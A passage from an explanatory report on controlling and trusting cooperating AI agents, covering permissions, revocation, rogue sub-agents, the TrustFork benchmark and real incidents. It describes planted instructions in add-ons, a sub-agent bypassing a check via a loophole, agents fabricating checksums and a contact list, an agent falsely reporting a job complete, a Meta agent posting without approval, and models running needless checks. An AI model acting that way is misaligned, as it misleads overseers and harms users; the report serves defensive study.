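With role-based permissions, an administrator gives each agent a role, such as "deployment", with a fixed set of permissions. Checking a role takes very little time. Because roles are usually broad, they seldom block legitimate work, but they also let the deployment agent release the payment page during a task that involves only the login page.

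Capabilities are narrower. The intake agent could give the deployment agent a capability to deploy only version 12 of the login page. A planted instruction to release the old version would then fail because the deployment agent would hold no reference to that version. However, whoever grants a capability must predict what the job needs. An agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another file must stop and ask for a capability, and developers who tire of this may hand out broader ones. A capability to use an entire email service, for example, gives an agent far more access than it needs to send one message. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforced capability limits all the way from the user to the tool.

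With authorisation at every call, software outside the model checks each action just before it happens. The check can cover the amount, the recipient, and whether someone has cancelled the task. It can also cover earlier steps, which matters when an agent is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to send email after reading the file.

| Approach | Basis for the decision | Delay | Blocked work |
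|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | The agent's fixed job | Very small | Little legitimate work, but little misuse within the role either |
| Capabilities | The references the agent holds | Small, unless the agent has to request another | Anything the person or agent planning the job didn't foresee |
| Check at every call | Current permissions, the details of the action and sometimes earlier steps | Milliseconds for simple rules, possibly minutes or hours for human approval | Depends on how well the rules fit the work |

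Delay is a weak reason not to check an agent's actions against simple rules. Besanson estimates that checking an amount or an identity takes between microseconds and a few milliseconds, and a check that requires a lookup takes tens of milliseconds. A strong model may take tens of seconds to choose its next step. He advises against asking a second language model to approve each action, because the second model roughly doubles the delay and is unpredictable in the same way as the agent.

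Human approval can take much longer. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average of λ per hour, and one reviewer can handle μ per hour. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours. If the reviewer can handle 12 requests an hour and receives 6, the average wait is 5 minutes. At 11 requests an hour, it rises to 55 minutes. Besanson uses a version of this model with several reviewers and proposes that the system refuse an action if nobody responds in time. In his example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for approval. Refusing unanswered requests is safer than letting them through, but the company will lose legitimate purchases when reviewers are busy.

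Frequent approval requests also tire reviewers. Surapani and colleagues warn that people start to approve mechanically, or grant broad permissions to stop the requests. They suggest narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reading, automatic checks at the tool for medium-risk actions, and human approval for actions such as payments, deletions and deployments.

Checking every call also works only as well as the rules being enforced. In Besanson's simulation of a purchasing department, checks before each action stopped every forbidden purchase when the rules were exact, but more violations got through as he introduced errors into the checks. There is no good basis yet for estimating how much legitimate work each approach would block. Surapani and colleagues say that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these controls, and that tests should report wrongful refusals, delay and the burden of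 approvals as well as the attacks stopped.

The approaches work best together. A role can limit what the deployment agent may ever do, a capability can restrict the agent to its current task, and a check at the deployment tool can confirm that the permission still applies. The tool is a better place for that check than the software next to the model because the agent has no other way to deploy anything, although the tool has less information about the task's purpose.

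### Taking permissions back

A permission that was appropriate when a job began may be wrong an hour later if the user has cancelled the task, someone has changed the agent's model or instructions, or a credential has leaked. Surapani and colleagues recommend distinguishing suspended agents from retired ones and deleting neither, so that the company keeps the records it needs to investigate.

In principle, the intersection rule makes permissions easy to withdraw. If the company removes all of the research agent's permissions, every chain that includes the agent loses its permissions too. This requires tools to recompute the intersection at each call. If the file store instead relies on a token that allows changes to the settings until 14:05, the research agent can keep changing them until then.

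Parakhin (2026), who works at the identity software company Okta, compares ways of closing this gap in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. Suppose an agent takes v actions per second. If its token is left to expire after T seconds, the agent can take up to v × T more actions. If the identity server sends a cancellation that takes d seconds to arrive, the limit is v × d. If a credential covers only n actions before the agent has to renew it, the limit is n, however fast the agent works.

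With 100 actions per time step, Parakhin's simulation allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions when tokens lasted 60 steps, 500 when a cancellation took 5 steps to arrive, and 50 when each credential covered 50 actions. The simulation adds little to the arithmetic because it rests on the same assumptions. Still, the comparison shows why companies should reconsider token lifetimes they chose for human users. A person making one request a second could make 60 more before a one-minute token expired, while an agent making 100 a second could make 6,000.

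Limiting credentials by number of actions means that agents have to contact the identity server more often and stop working when it is unavailable. With a limit of one action (n = 1), they have to check with the server at every call. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with 50-action credentials could take 500 actions in total.

Reid and colleagues say that a change of permissions must interrupt an agent in the middle of its task. But a sudden stop can do damage. If the deployment agent loses its permission after updating the customer database but before replacing the page that uses it, the old page may not work with the new database. Long jobs need points where an agent can stop safely, or tools that can finish or reverse a step already under way.

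### Sub-agents and jobs that carry on

Cancelling an agent's credential may not stop everything the agent started. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), the agent may have used its token to create another token, start a long-running job, or approve an operation that completes without checking the token again. Suppose the research agent has set up a nightly job, with its own credential, that refreshes the settings file. The company finds the error, cancels the agent's token and changes the limit back to 10, but that night the job writes 1,000 again. To prevent this, the company needs a record of everything that stems from the original permission, and it should treat each item as active until it has confirmed that the item has stopped.

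Sub-agents raise the same problem. If the research agent starts three helpers and then shuts down, the helpers may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that stops also tells its sub-agents to stop, and they do the same for any sub-agents of their own. This can fail when the orchestrator has crashed or is the faulty agent, so the platform running the agents should keep its own list of sub-agents and be able to stop them directly. As a fallback, Reid and colleagues suggest a maximum lifespan for each agent and limits on the number of sub-agents and how often they call tools.

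Another method makes a sub-agent's credential lapse unless there is regular proof that its parent is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites an existing design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which limits how long orphaned agents can continue, provided that its assumptions about timing and keys hold. A short interval between proofs stops orphans quickly, but a brief network failure might then stop healthy agents too. A faulty parent that is still running will keep supplying the proofs, so the company must also be able to revoke the parent's credential.

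### What rollback can restore

Stopping the agents leaves their earlier work in place. If the company has kept old versions of the settings file and the login page, it can roll back to them. It also has to find any work that depended on the mistake. If the coding agent copied 1,000 into the program, correcting the settings file won't change the page. If other agents have made legitimate changes to the file since then, restoring an old version would erase those changes too.

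*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request that an agent has already submitted. To cancel the request, the company needs the cooperation of the service carrying it out. If the action has already taken effect, the company may be able to offset it with another, as a shop does with a refund. But it can't undo the disclosure of information to an outsider. The company can reset the passwords of the customers whose accounts the intruder opened, but the intruder has already seen the information in those accounts.

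Rollback is easier if an agent's changes don't take effect immediately. The deployment agent could hold the new page in a waiting area for an hour. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to have the authority to stop the agent, pause the workflow or roll back such staged actions. Holding changes this way also delays every legitimate one by an hour.

### How many faulty actions get through

Parakhin's limits start from the moment the company revokes a credential. The agent may have been making mistakes for some time before that. If it takes at most r actions per minute, someone notices the fault after t_detect minutes, and revocation takes effect t_revoke minutes later, the number of faulty actions N satisfies:

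N ≤ r(t_detect + t_revoke)

An agent that takes 2 actions a minute can complete up to 90 faulty actions if the fault takes 30 minutes to detect and revoking the agent's permissions takes another 15. Up to 60 of those actions happen before detection, and even instant revocation would not prevent them. A company that can revoke permissions quickly therefore still depends on how quickly it finds faults.

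The rate r has to include every action the agent takes or triggers. If the agent starts four sub-agents that work at the same speed and repeat its mistake, the limit rises to 450. The time to revocation must run until the agent and its sub-agents have all stopped and none of their submitted requests remain.

The formula limits the number of actions but doesn't account for how much harm each one does. The research agent exposed several hundred accounts with a single faulty entry. As an example of slow revocation, Parakhin cites a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that deleted a live database. But an agent may be able to delete a database with a single command, and faster revocation would then come too late.

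Detecting and rolling back mistakes may be enough when the company can reverse an action, but irreversible actions need a limit in advance. Suppose an agent emails customers about the new login page, at 2 emails a minute. If the company relies on detection and revocation, up to 90 wrong emails could go out under the times above. If the email system pauses after 10 emails until a person has read a sample, at most 10 wrong emails can go out, even if nobody notices the problem for a week. The system has to count all the agents' emails together, since otherwise each new sub-agent could send another 10.

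If a single action could do unacceptable harm, an agent should not be allowed to take it on its own. The deployment agent might prepare the deletion of a customer database, but the database system should block it until a person approves. The company can also make the deletion reversible, for example by having the system hide the data for 30 days before erasing it.

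## What trusting authenticated agents by default does to their decisions

The coding agent finds the figure 1,000 in a shared settings file, under the research agent's verified name. It has to use the figure, question it or look it up again, and limits on permissions don't help it decide whether to believe the number. If the company has told its agents to trust one another by default, the coding agent will probably use it.

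### Good faith and zero trust

The main argument for default trust is that it saves effort. Chu and Huang (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that checking everything a partner does takes so much effort that it defeats the purpose of delegating. Trust also lets agents learn about one another, because an agent finds out how well its partner does a job by letting the partner do it. Most messages on a well-run network are presumably sound, so an agent that doubts all of them equally will spend most of its effort checking good work. Under default trust, the coding agent would doubt a message only when it had a specific reason, such as a limit a hundred times higher than usual.

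Security engineers have largely moved away from trust by default and towards what they call zero trust, which NIST describes in Special Publication 800-207. Under this approach, neither an identity nor a position on the company's network earns standing trust, and each request for access has to qualify separately. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over a trusted account gets all the trust that others place in it, and a legitimate user who starts acting harmfully keeps the trust they already had.

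Engineers developed zero trust to control access to files and services, so it doesn't cover whether the coding agent should believe a number. If the coding agent applied the same principle to content, it would ignore the research agent's name and consider only the evidence for the figure. This is probably too strict, since a source's past accuracy is also evidence.

The rules that AI companies publish for their models don't settle how much a model should trust another agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow a "clearly defined chain of command", which determines whose instructions apply. Under the first version, as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, instructions inside tool outputs "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow" by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes good judgement in real-world decisions part of its central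 aim. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) examined how the constitution and a December 2025 version of the Model Spec address other agents. Both documents treat the output of tools and sub-agents as information, but leave open how much weight a model should give another agent's answer when it disagrees. A model that followed these rules would not have to obey the research agent's instructions, but could still believe its claims.

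Default trust and zero trust both let agents respond to evidence, but they differ over what an agent should do before it has any. Default trust is safe only if agents withdraw it when they have reason to doubt another agent, and researchers have started to test whether agents do this.

### One risky agent in four

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks for studying what orchestrators do when their sub-agents disagree. In each task, an orchestrator receives an ordinary request, such as freeing disk space or installing an add-on, and has four sub-agents to do the work. Three work for the user, and the other has a private instruction to ignore a risk, carry out an attack hidden in the material, or gain control of the work. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, and only sub-agents it has authorised can make changes.

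The orchestrator chooses from a list of the four sub-agents. In some tasks the list hides their identities. In others it gives each sub-agent's model, its capability tier, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, and these labels may be true or swapped. The researchers tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in three harnesses, the programs that start the sub-agents and pass messages between them and the orchestrator. Not every model ran in every harness, so the tests covered 16 systems. They produced 27,826 valid runs.

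Averaged across the 16 systems, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent contradicted it. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100%. GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest rate of the eight models in the OpenCode harness, at 48.6%.

In one run, where all the agents' labels were true, a user asked for documentation of an installed add-on that contained planted instructions. The orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave the writing to a sub-agent listed as belonging to its own family. A reviewer from another family warned that the planted instructions were still active. The orchestrator passed the review to the writer, which left the instructions in place and reported the job complete.

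The result counts against default trust, but the 72.0% covers only runs in which there was a contradiction to act on. The researchers list 760 runs in which a response still determined the decision after evidence against it appeared, a small share of the total. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

One risky agent in four is also a much higher proportion than a company would expect, so TrustFork can't show how often default trust goes wrong in ordinary use. A language model scored the runs. In a sample of 96 runs, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time on whether the orchestrator had acted on a contradicted response.

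Acting on a risky response did not always cause damage. Kimi-K2.6 acted on the risky response in every contradicted run, yet it had the second-lowest harm score of the models in OpenCode. A company that looked only at outcomes would probably have considered it one of the safer models. Still, models have carried out harmful requests from other agents, so an orchestrator that ignores objections is relying on luck to avoid harm.

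### How labels steer the work

False labels made the orchestrator far more likely to hear from the risky sub-agent. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the list gave true family relationships, and in 74.6% when the list reversed them, showing relatives as outsiders and outsiders as relatives.

The difference narrowed as the work went on. With reversed labels, the risky response determined what the sub-agents did in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. The labels therefore influenced whom the orchestrator consulted more than whose plan it carried out. Swapping the names of two models had a similar effect. The risky sub-agent received a substantial part of the work in 79.1% of tasks, up from 64.2%.

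In the worked examples that Mao and colleagues give, the models behind the sub-agents change along with the labels, so some of the difference in these comparisons may come from the models.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), though it measured cooperation rather than safety. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into simple games. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader, and in another, they had to agree on which agent to remove. All the agents had the same goal, and none gained anything by favouring its own family. In some runs, the researchers kept the models the same but shuffled the family names the agents saw.

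The agents split into groups along the visible labels in all 24 configurations that had them, whether the labels were true or shuffled. They formed no such groups in the 12 configurations without labels. Colours had the same effect as family names. On average, agents with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more text to reach a decision, and their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% without labels.

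Identities that an organisation adds for accountability can make its agents work together less well. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest that agents should see only their peers' capabilities, while the orchestrator keeps their identities for accountability and fault-finding. But in TrustFork the labels misled the orchestrator, because it is also a language model. It would be safer to keep the identities in the ordinary software around the orchestrator, which can check credentials and write logs without showing the model any names.

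### Objections that come too late

Requiring the orchestrator to consult more agents is the obvious remedy, and it partly worked for Mao and colleagues. When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, it accepted unsafe claims in 33.5% of tasks with at least one unsafe response, compared with 63.8% when it could choose whom to consult. But the share of tasks in which the risk carried through to the final result fell by only five percentage points.

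One reason is that not all of the extra sub-agents objected. Evidence against the risky response rose from 16.2% to 35.2% of these tasks, but evidence in its favour also rose, from 39.0% to 64.5%. For instance, a sub-agent may confirm that an add-on has the right files in the right places without checking what the files do. The review agent similarly confirmed that the login page read its settings file correctly. When one response recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks, but it determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

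In tasks where all four sub-agents replied and some evidence contradicted a response, the risk carried through in 13.4% of cases when the orchestrator changed course before the first action and 56.5% when it changed course afterwards. Once a sub-agent had completed a dangerous action, the damage remained at the end of the run in 96.1% of cases.

The researchers didn't assign the timing at random, so these figures don't prove that an earlier correction would have saved the other runs. The orchestrators that corrected themselves early may have been more capable, or their tasks may have been easier. But timing can still matter, because a correction by the orchestrator doesn't uninstall a malicious add-on that a sub-agent has already installed.

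The effect of an objection also depended on the objector's family. When one sub-agent from the orchestrator's own family supplied the contradicting evidence, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the evidence came from another family. This happened even though orchestrators favour sub-agents from their own family. In the tasks with a same-family objector, the orchestrator had consulted the risky sub-agent first much more often (61.2% against 23.6%), so it already preferred the risky response more strongly when it received the objection.

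### Hiding identities, proving them and checking first

Mao and colleagues tested three ways to limit the influence of labels: hiding the identities, proving them genuine, and requiring a check before a sub-agent changed anything. They used a single orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. The table gives its scores for the severity of harm remaining at the end of the task, from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The scores are not percentages of runs that ended in harm.

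| | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Identities hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Identities proved genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Proving identities raised the harm score in all three harnesses, though the rise in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. The researchers attribute this to proof making a label more credible while leaving it visible. That seems plausible, because the proof covered only each sub-agent's provider and model. The risky sub-agent was the model it claimed to be, and the risk came from its private instruction. The configuration attestation described earlier also covers an agent's standing instructions, so it might have detected the instruction if someone had added it after approval.

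Proof of identity did improve six of the eight measures in Pi, including how often the orchestrator noticed the risk. Still, the experiment gives organisations reason to doubt that an orchestrator will make safer decisions just because it knows its sub-agents are genuine. It tested only one model and the results were mixed, so it doesn't show that organisations should stop authenticating their agents.

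Hiding identities gave the most consistent improvement, with better results on 20 of 24 scores across the eight measures and three harnesses. The orchestrator missed fewer risks in all three harnesses, but the final harm score rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi, so better awareness of a risk evidently did not always lead to a better result. Hiding identities also has a drawback that the benchmark doesn't measure, because a model that can't recognize its sub-agents from one job to the next can't learn which are reliable.

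Requiring agents to check before acting, a zero-trust measure, improved six of the eight measures in both OpenCode and Pi. In OpenClaw it improved only two, and the other six got worse. Checking helps little if the results don't reach the orchestrator, and OpenClaw often failed to pass sub-agents' replies back, so its orchestrator saw a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6% in OpenCode.

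The rule also had a loophole. The harness blocked a sub-agent's changes only until that sub-agent had performed an approved read-only operation, so the risky sub-agent could satisfy the rule itself by reading a file and then carry on. A check by someone else would have been harder to bypass. In OpenCode, the rule raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds, which gives some support to the concern that distrust slows work down.

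### When several trusted agents agree

An orchestrator that consults several agents may take their agreement as strong evidence. Soffer and colleagues tested how labels affect this in 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it answered correctly, it saw the question again in a new conversation, with answers from seven supposed participants who all chose the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model adopted the wrong option.

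The researchers then told the model which groups it and the others belonged to. They used three divisions: meaningless labels (Group Blue and Group Green), AI systems versus humans, and different model families. In a separate experiment, they labelled the participants as having or lacking a safety credential, such as a passed safety audit.

| Who chose the wrong answer | Conformity without reasoning | Conformity with reasoning |
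|---|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Participants with a safety credential | 19.6% | Not tested |
| The same, when the model also has the credential | 23.5% | Not tested |
| The same, but one participant without the credential answers correctly | 35.8% | Not tested |

The credential raised conformity more than group membership did, although passing a safety audit doesn't make an agent better at school science or logic puzzles. The model had already shown that it could answer the questions correctly.

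The last result is the most worrying, because the model became more likely to choose the wrong answer when a participant without the credential gave the right one. People react very differently. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with it about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the right answer.

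The result was similar when the dissenter was human. The models adopted a wrong answer from other AI systems 17.4% of the time, and 20.0% of the time when a human in the group answered correctly. If three agents approve the login page and an employee objects to the 1,000 in the same comment thread, an agent weighing the comments might underrate the employee's objection. The employee should be able to block the change without having to persuade the agent.

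Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also reduced the effects of group membership, which were no longer statistically significant on average, though a small effect remained for the meaningless colours. This is encouraging because agents that plan their work usually reason before they act. But the researchers tested credentials only without reasoning, so we can't infer that reasoning would remove the much larger effect of a credential. They also cite research in which reasoning made models less likely to accept a correct majority answer, so reasoning may simply make a model less likely to change its answer, even when it should.

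The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and are well behind the current frontier. Without labels or reasoning, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed about 7% of the time, compared with about 28% for the smallest models. The participants also gave single-letter answers without explanation, whereas agents at work normally give reasons and can reply to one another. The direction of the effects is therefore more informative than their magnitude.

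Soffer and colleagues recommend authenticated communication, so that agents can't claim credentials they don't have. This would stop false claims, but a genuine credential looks the same to the model as a false one, and its holder can still be wrong. Their other main recommendation, that each agent commit to an answer before seeing any other agent's, deals with both problems. For example, the review agent could look up a sensible limit on wrong password attempts before reading the research agent's figure of 1,000, and then compare the two. If it reads that figure first, its agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

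### Trust based on a partner's record

A record of good work is a better reason to trust an agent than a label is. Chu and Huang tested whether models use such records sensibly. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a test, help the partner or take over. The prompt describes how the partner's performance works and what each option costs, and the model sees results as it goes.

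Because they specify all the rules, the researchers can calculate the best decision at every point. If h is everything the model has seen so far, the expected cost of an action a is:

Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) V(h, a, o)

Here c is the immediate cost, o is what the model might observe next, and V is the lowest expected cost from then on. The best action has the lowest Q. A test adds to the immediate cost, so it is worthwhile only if its result could improve later decisions by more than that added cost.

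GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

Many of the errors came from too much caution. In 32 scenarios, the best first step was not to test the partner. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Across all the models, more than half of the unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered their expected later losses by only 0.046.

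Some models also adjusted to evidence in the right direction but by too much. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. A test that only checked whether they became more careful after a failure would have missed this mistake. Giving the models the exact probabilities corrected some errors but introduced others.

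These results partly support the case for default trust. If agents are free to decide when to check one another, many will waste money on checks that can't change anything. They also skip some checks that would be worth the price, so telling them to be more suspicious or more trusting would not be enough.

GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly perfect decisions in the benchmark whose prompt stated the rules and costs, but in TrustFork it still acted on the risky response in about half of the contradicted cases. The tasks differ in many ways, so this is not a direct comparison. One likely reason for the gap is that the orchestrator in TrustFork isn't told how reliable each sub-agent is. It has to recognise that a warning in the middle of a long reply should change who does the work. Real work is more like TrustFork in this respect, since the company's coding agent will rarely know how often the research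 agent is wrong about login limits.

An agent's past record is also a limited guide to how it will perform. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a software update changes the partner's performance on one kind of job but not on others, so its earlier results on that job become less informative. A company that replaces the research agent's model should treat the agent's old record with similar caution, even if the agent keeps its name and key. A spotless record on ordinary research also may not show how an agent handles a page with planted instructions, because the agent may never have encountered one.

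### Believing the sender and believing the message

As long as the keys are secure, the company's agents can safely rely by default on what a valid signature proves about the sender. But to judge whether 1,000 is a sensible limit, the coding agent needs the page the figure came from, a second source, or a record of how accurate the research agent has been on similar questions.

Agents can assume good faith from one another and still check each other's claims. The coding agent can ask where the number came from without suspecting the research agent of anything. The company could require the research agent to attach its source to every figure, and show the coding agent both without the research agent's name. The file store would still record who wrote the entry.

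TrustFork also suggests that an orchestrator should not be the only judge of whether an objection matters. When an agent raises a specific objection, ordinary software could hold the deployment until a person or an independent check has resolved it. A faulty agent that kept objecting could then hold up everyone's work, so the company would need to limit which objections can stop a job and investigate any agent whose objections repeatedly prove baseless.

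## When a legitimate agent produces the faulty output

Agents with valid identities have already caused trouble without an attacker's involvement. At Meta in March 2026, an agent's bad advice led to an internal data exposure. In the AI Village in 2025, four agents lost several days of work because of something one agent had made up.

### Bad advice on Meta's internal forum

A Meta engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent should have shown its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice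 from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

The agent should not have posted without approval, but the post alone didn't expose the data. If the engineer had read the answer privately, found it convincing and pasted it into the thread, the employee could have followed the same bad advice. The employee acted on the advice using their own permissions, so the agent needed no access to the data, and tighter limits on which systems it could change would have made no difference.

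Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied that a human could also have posted wrong advice, and that the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. That is fair, but The Verge counters that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it. Clayton added that a footer identified the author as a bot, and that the engineer acknowledged this in the thread. The engineer followed the advice anyway, so identifying the author correctly didn't prevent the incident, because the advice itself still needed testing.

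### The contact list that never existed

In the AI Village, the false information passed through more agents. Four agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were organising a 100-person event to celebrate a story they had written. During the planning, o3 invented a 93-person contact list. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the Village, Claude Sonnet created an empty file because it mistook o3's request to look up the list for an instruction to make one.

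During the four-day search that followed, Claude Opus tried to rebuild the missing contacts from its own mailbox, but the resulting list consisted of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. According to an AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, o3 reported checksums (codes computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there.

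The false item entered the agents' shared memory, but the other agents ignored real artwork for the story that Gemini emailed to all of them. AI Digest couldn't explain why some information entered the shared memory and some didn't.

Persistent memory made correction harder because it carried errors from one day to the next. The agents also came to believe that their sign-up form had lost some responses. An organiser told them that this was false, and that one agent had probably hallucinated it and the rest had recorded it in their memories.

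The damage was small. The agents ran for only two hours a day, and 23 people still came to the event. But using models from three companies didn't protect the group. Reid and colleagues conclude from this case that diversity can lessen such a cascade without preventing it.

### How a guess becomes an accepted fact

An error can become more credible as agents pass it on, even if none of them adds evidence for it. Suppose the research agent finds no clear guidance on password attempts and guesses a limit. It sends the coding agent a message in ordinary English: "Login limit set to 1,000 in line with current guidance." The message includes neither a source for the guidance nor any sign that the limit was a guess.

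The settings file preserves even less, only the setting's name and the number, so a guess looks exactly like a carefully checked figure. The coding agent then builds the page around the number and writes a test that confirms the page locks after 1,000 attempts. The test passes, but it only shows that the code matches the file.

If nobody notices the problem, another agent may later document the company's security rules. It finds 1,000 in the settings, the code and the tests, and writes that 1,000 is the company standard. The next time the research agent looks for a suitable limit, it finds this document and cites it. The number now has four apparent sources, all of which go back to the same guess.

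Retelling can also remove the information a reader needs to judge a claim. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) mentions the agent's inaccurate advice and the exposed data but omits the employee who followed the advice. Someone who relied on the summary could easily conclude that the agent had changed the access settings itself.

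### Five hops from origin to symptom

Errors spread in similar ways in recorded agent runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them working on research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, the point where the failure became visible, and each step in between that reused the faulty information.

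The median run had five such hops between the error's origin and its symptom (range two to eight). Errors usually entered early. In the larger of the two collections, the median entry point was 18% of the way through the run. A typical error began as a false entry in one agent's plan or notes, went to another agent in a message, and then led to an action.

In 42% of the runs, the original fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. Misread or dropped observations accounted for another 11%. Fabrications surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5, although the second figure comes from only ten runs. Misreadings may take longer to surface because they stay closer to the real material and so look less odd.

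The agents often had enough information to stop the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against it before the failure. In 41 of those runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

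An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed all the false information, and only four removed part of it. When an agent made a new plan, it typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents catch an error and recover. Claude annotated the runs following written instructions, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well its judgements agree with people's, though they did compare its results with existing human labels for 88 runs. In 59% of those runs, the step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the one people had marked as decisive. These steps can differ because people were looking for the mistake whose correction would have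 saved the run, which can come after the first wrong entry. The broad pattern of early errors and unused evidence is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Predicting how far an error will spread

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which uses measurements of individual agents to predict, before a failure happens, where errors will spread.

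The method runs the same job twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed. It scores factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task separately, because an agent can turn one kind of error into another.

From these scores, the researchers estimate two things for each agent v:

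x_in = A_v f_v and x_out = M_v x_in

Here f_v lists the changes in everything sent to the agent. The matrix A_v estimates how they combine into a change in its input, and M_v estimates how much of that change appears in its output. An agent that corrects most errors has small numbers in M_v.

With only one kind of error and a simple chain of agents, REPA makes its prediction by multiplying. Suppose the planted error changes the coding agent's input by 0.9. If the coding agent passes on 80% of a change and the review agent passes on 50%, the predicted change in the review agent's output is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If the review agent also reads the faulty settings file directly, the error reaches it by a second route, and REPA adds the effect of that route.

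For a whole network, the formula is:

ŷ = C (I + W + W² + … + W^L) M B z

The planted error is z, B directs it to the agents that receive it, and M collects the M_v matrices of all the agents. W carries changes from one agent's output to the next agent's, so W² covers routes with two handoffs and W^L covers the longest route. The identity matrix I leaves its input unchanged and covers the case with no handoffs. C selects the final output, and ŷ is the predicted change in it.

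Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six ways of organising agents, using three Qwen models. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly planted errors affected the final answer and compared this ranking with REPA's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler method, which predicted the final change directly from the planted error without modelling the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of a change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 or 0.26. This makes it better suited to finding the weak points in a network than to forecasting how much damage an error will do.

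The researchers also found that false information given to a single agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while false information in material that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate on clean material but still lost 21 to 33 points. The size of the loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the oldest of the three models, shared errors cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when every agent could exchange messages with the others, but only from 34% to 28% when agents worked in rounds of feedback.

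This makes a mistake in a shared settings file especially harmful. However, the tests used short questions and a single family of models, and the scoring is uncertain. The scoring model agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on hallucination (0.60). Yu and colleagues say this check doesn't validate the scores behind their main predictions, because those scores came from an earlier procedure.

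### Three agents and a vote

Because one agent can be wrong, the company could ask three and take the majority answer. This helps more if the agents make their mistakes independently.

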